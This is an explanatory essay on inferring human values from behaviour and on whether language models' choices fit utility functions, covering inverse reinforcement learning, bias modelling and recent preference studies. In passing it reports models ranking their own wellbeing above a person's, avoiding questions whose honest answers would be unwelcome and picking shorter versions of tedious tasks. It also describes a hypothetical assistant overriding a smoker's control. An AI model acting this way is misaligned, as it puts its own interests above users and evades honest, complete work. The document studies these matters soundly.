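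A decision theorist can fairly object that expected utility theory already includes this calculation. If we assign utilities only to having the flu and not having it, and use Miriam's probabilities, the vaccine gets a value of 6, or 0 if she is immune. So the criticism applies to functions that assign a number to the vaccine itself and leave out her beliefs about what it does. De Font-Reaulx himself suggests adding a model of how she thinks one thing leads to another.

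Not every reason is about causes and effects, though. Abe may keep his promise because he gave his word, without expecting anything good to come of it. The three-stage model can represent this kind of reason because it can evaluate an option by whether it keeps a promise.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how such questions are handled in 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values. Of these papers, 79% never defined or described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The last two figures are probably higher than they would be for the field as a whole, because the review only included papers that cited at least one of four influential works, most of which are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback. The review also classified 66% of the papers as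 describing values thinly and 3% as describing them thickly, but that result is shaky because pairs of readers agreed on this classification only 53% of the time.

### Where a single number is enough

Leaving out reasons is also what makes a reward function short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that much of its practical usefulness comes from this.

Some tasks, such as the game of Go, suit a single reward. According to a lecture from McGill University, earlier researchers worked separately on recognising shapes, on local tactics and on endgames. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, maximised the number of games it won and developed all of these skills together. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and the final position shows who has won, so the reward doesn't need to depend on anyone's reasons or on earlier moves.

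A single number can also work well for planning delivery routes, or for predicting what a shopper will buy when prices change a little. In these cases, people have usually agreed on how to make trade-offs, and new situations resemble the old ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning rewards from people suits narrow tasks like these, but not a general assistant that has to help with all sorts of problems.

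Some alignment researchers whom Smart and colleagues quote assume they can keep a very capable system from causing a catastrophe without first settling what human values are. If the aim is only to rule out outcomes that almost everyone would hate, a rough function might be good enough, provided it still gives those outcomes low numbers in new situations. The number 6 is enough to predict that Miriam will get her usual flu jab next winter, but an assistant that booked the appointment after she had become immune would waste her afternoon.

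## Can unusual values be told apart from mistakes?

Designers who want a machine to act on someone's values usually have to infer those values from what the person does. But people also make mistakes, so the designer has to decide which actions reflect what they care about. Suppose Leo smokes a packet of cigarettes a day and says he wants to stop. Here are four explanations:

- He values smoking above his health and plans well. He only says he wants to stop because people expect it.
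- He values his health more, but he gives too much weight to the pleasure in front of him.
- He values nothing at all, and he both smokes and talks about stopping by reflex.
- He hates smoking, and he reliably does the opposite of what he wants.

All four explanations fit what Leo does, and it is surprisingly hard to say what rules any of them out, even the reflex and the perverse smoker, which hardly anyone would take seriously.

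### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons for doing this, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It could help to model how people and animals learn, and it could supply the reward for a machine that has to behave well in some domain. Engineers have used it to infer human drivers' goals and then to guide self-driving cars on roads where nobody had demonstrated the right behaviour.

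If people always chose the best option, a single slip would be enough to refute the correct reward function. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options exponentially more often, which they call Boltzmann choice or noisy rationality. For two options it gives

P(smoke) = e^(α × value of smoking) / (e^(α × value of smoking) + e^(α × value of not smoking)).

The number α measures how reliably someone chooses the better option. If α is 0, he chooses at random. If smoking is worth 1 more to Leo than not smoking, he smokes 73% of the time when α is 1 and 95% of the time when α is 3.

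An observer can run this calculation backwards. Suppose Leo accepts nine out of ten cigarettes that people offer him. The odds are 9 to 1, so α times the difference in value must be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If α is 1, smoking is worth 2.2 more to him than not smoking, but if α is 2, it is worth only 1.1 more. So the size of the difference depends on α, which researchers often set to 1. For any positive α, however, the formula implies that Leo places a higher value on whichever option he chooses more often. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model could predict a regretful daily smoker's behavior very well and still be wrong about what he values.

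Behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward function even when the assumption is true. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines the function only up to a "state-dependent potential". For example, we could add a reward of 10 when Leo enters the kitchen and subtract 10 when he leaves it. These changes cancel out over a day that starts and ends in bed, so they would not change what he does. This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, and watching people in several environments can reduce it.

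### Why any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming that people choose well. They treat a person's policy as the output of a "planner" applied to a reward function:

policy = planner(reward).

The planner is everything that turns a person's values into actions, including their biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to work out both the values and the planner from it.

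Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. If Leo smokes by reflex, he has this kind of planner, and his smoking is consistent with his valuing health, smoking or stamp collecting.

Reversing both the reward and the planner produces the perverse Leo. If smoking has a reward of 1 and not smoking has a reward of 0, a planner that picks the highest reward will smoke. If smoking has a reward of −1 instead, a planner that picks the lowest reward will also smoke. The two planners act the same way in every situation, even though the first Leo gets what he wants and the perverse Leo never does.

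A machine built to help Leo could not rule out any reward function without making some assumption about his planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine did, its shortfall under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Watching Leo for longer, or seeing what he does when cigarettes cost more, wouldn't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what Leo would do in every situation, and all the rival explanations fit that behaviour. Asking Leo doesn't avoid the problem either, because his answer is one more piece of behaviour. To rely on it, we have to assume that he knows what he wants and is telling the truth.

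### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists can always find several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer a simple one. That preference should apparently favour the theory that Leo is ordinary over the theory that he is perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

No explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself, because anyone who has the planner and the reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other. But three absurd explanations are hardly any longer than the policy:

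- The planner always produces the policy, and every reward is 0.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

The reward function that gives 1 to every action the policy prescribes works the same way as the utility function under which a twitching robot counts as a perfect maximiser.

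Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be much longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects a person in each situation. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is irrational, and that one person may change her mind when asked again. A sensible explanation of Leo would therefore include information that is not in his behaviour.

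They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Leo's brain produces his behaviour. If it contains something like values and something like a planner, the shortest program for his behaviour may already contain both, so the sensible explanation need not be longer than the absurd ones. But even then, someone could reverse both parts with a few extra symbols, so simplicity would still hardly distinguish Leo from a man who wants the opposite of everything Leo wants.

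Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get these from observation alone. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions with Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems loose, because what Leo values is a fact about him, and there may be evidence for it besides his behaviour.

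They describe one possible source of such evidence. A woman playing poker has a very strong hand, but her opponent is behaving as if his is even better. She calls his bet. She may want his money and judge her chances by the cards, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge her chances by his confidence, which suggests she will lose. Her behaviour in this game is the same either way, but the calculations behind it are different. If we could read those calculations, we could tell what she wanted. To do this with a human brain, we would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents her opponent's confidence.

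### Assuming a particular bias

Researchers can make progress by assuming that people have particular biases. Evans and colleagues model present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what will happen soon. In their model, a person divides the value of something d days away by 1 + k × d, where k measures how strong the bias is. Suppose a cigarette gives Leo pleasure worth 10 at once and does harm worth 15 the next day. If k is 1, he sees his options like this:

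- Smoking today is worth 10 − 15/2 = 2.5, so he smokes.
- Smoking ten days from now is worth 10/11 − 15/12 = −0.34, so he plans not to.

Leo smokes every day and sincerely intends to stop next week. He is biased toward immediate rewards. Without that bias, he would value a cigarette at 10 for the pleasure minus 15 for the harm to his health, or −5, and he would never smoke. An observer who knows about the bias can therefore conclude that he values his health more than smoking.

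Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers values, beliefs and biases together. It calculates how likely people with different combinations of these would be to act as the observed person did. In one example, a woman walks towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and enters the shop instead. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a branch nearer to where she started. The program infers that she probably wanted to reach the café and did not foresee the temptation, unless she chooses almost at random. Another woman takes a longer route that avoids the shop, perhaps because she knows she would give in.

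They then compared the program with human judges in three experiments. In one, 120 people who knew that the walker had gone to the café before gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and they more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop or liking the other one better. The program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation.

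In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and reach the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought she did. A model that left out present bias would infer that she preferred doughnuts, because she chose them more often.

The margin of error on the 54% was seven percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided. A bigger problem is that the walkers were imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check. The experiments show that the program makes some of the same normative assumptions as people, but not that those assumptions are correct.

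Assuming the wrong bias can also be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who assumed she had present bias might infer that she enjoyed writing through the night. They joke that a machine might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

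An observer who knows an agent's bias can use it to infer what the agent wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with one reward above it and one below. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from its choice. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it prefers.

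### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid guessing the bias by having a neural network learn the planner. They simulated agents that moved around small mazes looking for rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to temptation, saw only nearby rewards or misjudged the risk of slipping. Some also made random errors.

They knew that Armstrong and Mindermann's result ruled out learning without assumptions, so they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. They then added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the network started out imitating a perfect planner and adjusted from there. In the other, the researchers told it the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. They scored each method by how much reward someone could collect by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred:

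| What the method assumed about the agents | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| They plan perfectly | 67% |
| They follow Boltzmann choice | 80% |
| They have an unknown bias but plan almost perfectly | 86% |
| They have an unknown bias, and most rewards are known | 90% |
| They have an unknown bias, with no further assumption | 3% |

Learning the bias helped, but the neural networks planned poorly. When the agents planned perfectly, an exact planner obtained 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the networks that learned the bias. Shah and colleagues judged that the networks' inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

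The network with no further assumption correctly predicted perfect planners' moves in new mazes 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the network that started from a perfect planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It had found a planner and a reward function that together predicted the agents well, though neither was close to the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect this result. It shows that good predictions don't necessarily mean a machine has learned someone's values.

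The assumption that people plan in the same way across similar tasks may also fail outside a maze. Leo might plan carefully for his pension but badly when deciding whether to smoke.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning, and notes that earlier methods assumed a person's policy stays fixed. Someone who has just moved to a town may eat in several bad cafés before she finds one she likes, and an observer who gave all her visits equal weight would misjudge her taste. Unlike a bias, which may persist, mistakes of this kind disappear as she gains experience.

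### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study biases that distort what a person learns from experience. Suppose a diner has a good meal on half of her visits to a restaurant, but sees a fifth of the bad meals as good. She then experiences

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60%

of her visits as good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant where 60% of the meals really are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only where such people eat can do no better than guess which of them is biased. In their simulations, programs trained to tell the two apart were right 50% of the time. An observer who could also see how the meals turned out was able to learn the difference.

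The result is better for confirmation bias, where someone discounts bad experiences more heavily the more she expects good ones. The observer can make her favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person soon gives up on it, while a biased person discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types almost completely. A version that let the simulated people choose freely took 27 rounds.

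Biechy and colleagues admit that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice. Their test also works only if the person belongs to one of the types in their model. A diner might keep going back after 16 bad meals because the owner is an old friend and she thinks stopping would be disloyal. The test would classify her loyalty as confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, changing goals and other causes could also explain what people do, so a test like theirs still needs a normative assumption.

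### Mistakes as a good use of limited thought

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that many apparent errors come from people making good use of limited time and brainpower. They call this way of explaining behavior resource-rational analysis.

For example, suppose a woman has to guess how long a train journey takes. The answer is 40 minutes, but she has just heard someone mention the number 100, so she starts from there. Each round of thinking halves her error and takes as much effort as it would be worth to avoid being 5 minutes out:

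| Rounds of thinking | Remaining error | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 20 | 23.75 |

Her best choice is to stop after three rounds and say 47.5 minutes. If she had started from 10 minutes, her best choice would have been to stop after two rounds and say 32.5. An irrelevant number changed her answer, even though she could not have used her effort better. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues explain anchoring in roughly this way.

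With this approach, an observer who can measure how much time and effort thinking takes can predict a person's errors instead of inventing a new bias for each one. The approach also rules out the perverse Leo, because no shortage of time or brainpower would make it sensible for him to do the opposite of what he wants. But it does so by assuming that people pursue their values as well as their limits allow, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be learned from observation.

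The effort it takes to resist a temptation is also hard to measure. If Leo finds it exhausting to resist a cigarette, he may value his health and be doing the best he can. If he finds it easy, he probably prefers to smoke. An observer who is free to assume any level of effort can explain Leo's smoking with either set of values.

Armstrong and Mindermann briefly discuss a version in which people's biases were the best use of limited computation in their ancestors' environment. They think this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly what evolution selects for, when people's actual goals are different. A theory that starts from people's own goals avoids the second objection, but it requires the observer to know those goals already.

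### Is there a rational person inside?

Welfare economists face the same problem when they try to measure how well off people are. They have traditionally assumed that people are better off when they get what they prefer, but this assumption is hard to apply when preferences depend on irrelevant details. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back. Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly.

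In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this method. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the inner agent supplies the reward function and the shell causes the planner's errors. Infante and colleagues think psychology gives us no good reason to believe the inner agent exists, which is a more basic doubt than whether an observer can find the right pair of planner and reward function.

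They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers confused by the tariffs often pay more than they need to. We can safely assume that people would rather pay less. There is no such obvious standard for the price of the mug. The two prices can't both be right, but we can't tell from them whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

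Choices about food are similar. In another study, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of the choice seems irrelevant to what they should eat a week later, but that doesn't settle whether they really wanted an apple or a Mars bar.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend arranging a cafeteria so that customers choose what is better by their own judgement. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that it is a mistake to blame errors of reasoning for choices that depend on context. Suppose a customer who reasons perfectly sees a cake at the front of the counter and wants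 it, but knows she would have wanted fruit if the fruit had been there instead. She has no false belief to correct. Like the professor with circular preferences, she can see that her preferences conflict, but reasoning alone does not tell her which to keep.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He agrees that nobody has an inner rational agent, but denies that economists need to assume one. His example is a woman who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. He thinks we can say she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, because her regret and her general concern for her health are real features of her psychology. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that this example makes sense only if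 we assume an inner rational agent.

Hausman seems right that the woman's regret is evidence, and we can use it without imagining a second person inside her. A defender of his view could define her purified preferences as the ones she would have if all her attitudes were consistent. But she could become consistent by giving up the regret instead of the cake. If she had grown up in a family that considered all pleasure shameful, we might think she really wanted the cake and the regret was the distortion. We can't choose between these readings without assuming which of her feelings to trust.

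Similar evidence can help with Leo. If he throws his cigarettes away every Sunday and pays a friend to refuse to give him more, the simplest sensible explanation is that he wants to stop and expects to be tempted. If he smokes only because he believes it is harmless, he has made a different kind of mistake. Finding that mistake does not settle whether a machine should help him get what he wants now or what he would want if he had true beliefs, a question de Font-Reaulx raises with a similar case.

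Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine which regards a person as irrational could best serve the values it thinks he has by taking control away from him. If the machine has misread Leo, it might lock up his cigarettes when he actually prefers a shorter life with tobacco. It could instead offer him the key and ask whether he wants the cupboard kept locked. That would leave the decision to him, though his answer might be a mistake.

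## Do language models have values that a utility function describes?

A language model is a program that a company trains to continue text and then trains further to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, in slightly different words, in fresh conversations where it has no memory of the earlier ones. They can't do this with Leo, who would remember being offered the cigarette before. They can also sometimes inspect the calculations behind the model's answers. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether the choices of language models fit a utility function, and in many experiments they do. But the same kind of model can fail a slightly stricter test, and a ranking that predicts a model's answers may have no effect on how well the model works.

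### From answers to scores

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers. This gave a percentage for each pair. For example, a model might pick the kayak over a parrot 84% of the time.

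To turn the percentages into utilities, they used a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its score varies. Whenever the question comes up, each outcome draws a score at random from its own bell curve, and the higher score wins. The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

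where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances are 2, it falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%. Economists call models like this random utility models. The Boltzmann formula that researchers apply to people like Leo is another, with a slightly different curve for the noise.

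Researchers then test the scores on pairs they held back from the fitting. This makes the exercise much less empty than giving a twitching robot a utility function, because the scores can easily fail the test. Thurstone's model tries to predict the choices in all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes from only 1,000 numbers, and no set of scores would keep predicting the choices of a language model that chose at random.

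### What *Utility Engineering* found

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. The fitted scores predicted choices better for larger, more capable models, which also chose more decisively. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss had settled every pair.

The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. They scored a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average of its prizes' scores. This was also true when a model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election scored about the same as the average over the possible candidates. Larger models also seemed to value some things as means to an end. They scored a step such as working hard roughly in line with the chance that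 it would lead to something good, like a promotion. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the scores no longer fitted this pattern.

The most controversial results came from comparing different quantities of things. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and one atheist's life as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model's answers might contradict these preferences if someone asked about them directly.

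These exchange rates depend on a further step. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve

U(N lives) = a × ln(N) + b,

where b is the score for saving one life and a measures how much the number of lives matters. Suppose Japan's b is higher than America's by 0.23 and a is the same for both. If a is 1, one Japanese life is worth 1.26 American lives, but if a is 0.1, it is worth ten. A model can therefore have a shocking exchange rate because it leans heavily towards one country, or because it leans slightly and hardly responds to the number of lives. Ignoring the number would be a serious fault too, but it is a different fault from despising Americans.

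### Letting the model say "no preference"

GPT-4o had to favour one country or the other in these comparisons. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked it to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons on a five-point scale that included it.

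They conclude that the unequal values came largely from the way the question was asked. That may be right, but OpenAI presumably trained GPT-4o to treat people equally, so it may give the neutral answer whenever one is available and still lean one way when it has to choose. That lean would matter to a hospital that used GPT-4o to decide which of two patients to treat. GPT-4o might also have a preferential gap between the two options, like Nora's between teaching and the orchestra, instead of being indifferent. Adding one life to one side would test this, because GPT-4o should keep answering "No preference" only if it had a gap.

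Forced choices can't distinguish these cases, because they make a model's preferences look complete whether or not they are. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive and consistent answers as a sign of completeness. Such answers are a reasonable measure of how often a model has a clear favourite, but they don't show that the model can rank every pair.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters, which the researchers had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The ratings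 shifted when a model had to give its reasons first, and when the prompt gave it the role of a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks and found much more stable preferences. They translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long stretches of computer code before the question, but the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A model will rank an asteroid strike below a kayak however the question is worded, but it may only slightly prefer one answer to a survey question about politics or religion, so a small change to the prompt can change its choice. Khan and colleagues accept that their experiments are limited, and that models' preferences may be stable in some narrow circumstances.

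### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder on a task when it would advance something they prefer, as a person who cares deeply about saving tigers might work harder on a grant application to fund it. They first fitted Thurstone scores to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scores predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any model and domain was 0.889.

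They then asked each model to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one entry and from the bottom third for the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

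| What the researchers compared | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator against "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes was not detectably different from the 50% that chance alone would give. The other comparisons rule out some less interesting explanations. The models could write better when told to, and the judges could tell the difference. The models also didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund, because they wrote worse for causes that the researchers had chosen as harmful.

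Perhaps the models are like a conscientious translator, who wouldn't do worse work because she disliked the client's charity. But they weren't already doing their best, since telling them to try harder improved their work. They may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, although that wouldn't explain why harmful causes made a difference. The most natural conclusion is that training made the models generally reluctant to help with harmful things, while their finer ranking of countries and policies had little influence on their writing.

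That ranking could still influence other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues had also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the scores apply beyond choices between "A" and "B", but the answers are still only claims about what the models would do.

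### Making models do what they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models from ten companies and made them carry out their choices. In each trial, a model named one of two tasks on the first line of its answer and then began to do it.

Some choices were between a short and a long version of the same task. Models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. This pattern is hard to explain as models doing what they were trained to do, because companies usually reward them for completing tedious work.

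Models also chose between questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora and wrote 20 more by letting models produce whatever they liked, then working out questions that would lead to similar texts. They call these 20 "leisure" questions, and nearly every model preferred them to all other kinds. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The team estimates that such a question would lose about 86% of comparisons with an otherwise similar one. Models were more willing to take on technical and scientific work than real estate tasks.

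More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for hypothetical outcomes. This makes it less likely that the earlier pattern came from asking odd questions, such as those about kayaks. However, Wang and colleagues had to correct for several models' strong tendency to choose an option because of its position.

Wang and colleagues compare their method with experiments in which people have to live with what they choose. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows whether sorting 160 words is any burden to a language model. The preference for leisure questions could also be explained without anything like enjoyment. A model that tends to produce a certain kind of text when left alone may pick the question that leads to such text because of the same tendency. Wang and colleagues can accept this explanation, because by a preference they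 mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. The models do have preferences about their work in that behaviourist sense.

### When one ranking is not enough

Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has a single ranking with some noise, A should be further ahead of C than of either neighbour, so it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. In general, if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, it requires

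p(A, C) ≥ the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models on this condition. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more inhabitants and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman. The violations were larger than a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

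Chawla and colleagues say that every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, including Thurstone's. This is true if the noise is the same for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then

- P(A over B) = Φ(1/1) = 84%
- P(B over C) = Φ(1/4) = 60%
- P(A over C) = Φ(2/4) = 69%

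The last figure should be at least 84%, so the condition fails even though A, B and C have a single ranking. A violation of the condition therefore doesn't refute the model in *Utility Engineering*. The athlete, the executive and the old woman are a bigger problem for the model. In Thurstone's model, the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time, so majority preferences can't form a cycle, whatever the variances are.

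Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may contain several rankings and draw on a different one from one answer to the next. Imagine three equally common rankings:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Suppose a language model makes each choice by picking at random from three equally likely rankings, which are ABC, BCA and CAB, with the best option first. Each ranking is transitive, but the model would choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, so its most common choices would form a cycle. Political theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, which also arises when three people with these rankings vote on each pair. The idea that a model draws on several rankings has some appeal, since language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree with each other.

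A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.57 for a set of human answers and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. For jokes, however, the number for Gemma 4 31B was 3.12. The highest numbers are doubtful because the method became less reliable with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

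These rankings probably aren't all values, either. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 rankings for the populations of American cities. Which city is bigger is a matter of fact, not value, so the model was probably just unsure or confused. Uncertainty or confusion may also explain some of the moral answers. And a mixture of rankings doesn't account for every inconsistency, because Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the runaway car even though a single ranking described its answers best. Chawla and colleagues mention other possible sources of inconsistency, including comparisons along several dimensions, which produced Fred's circular preferences about dinner.

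### Seven kinds of wrongdoing

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas more strictly. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm. They divided the acts into six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices for each model. They also read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated questions.

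In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more likely answer to every question. In just 8 sets, the model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. A mixture of rankings could account for only 13 sets.

A mixture of rankings can fail to fit a model's choices even when those choices contain no cycles. If A is above B in 90% of the rankings and B is above C in 90%, then A must be above C in at least 80%. No mixture fits a model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time, even though its more likely answers fit the single ranking A, B, C. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture of rankings fits the probabilities. A mixture could predict better than a single ranking and still not fit the probabilities, so the two sets of results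 contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

The order in which two acts are presented has no bearing on which is worse, but reversing it changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm went from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have sensible and very similar moral rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. Suppose a model calls A worse than B with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.6, so A looks worse, even though the model usually calls B worse when asked in the second order.

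*Utility Engineering* averages each model's answers over the two orders of the options. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answer "A" whatever the options are, and they interpret this as a way to express indifference when there is no neutral answer. Counting such answers as 50–50 improved their predictions. This is a good approach if the habit appears only when two outcomes are nearly tied. But if order affects a large share of the answers, as it did here, the averaged ranking doesn't describe the answers a user would get, because a user presents the options in one order.

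The models answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might have changed their conclusions. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions in language models, though models that reasoned longer complied much better.

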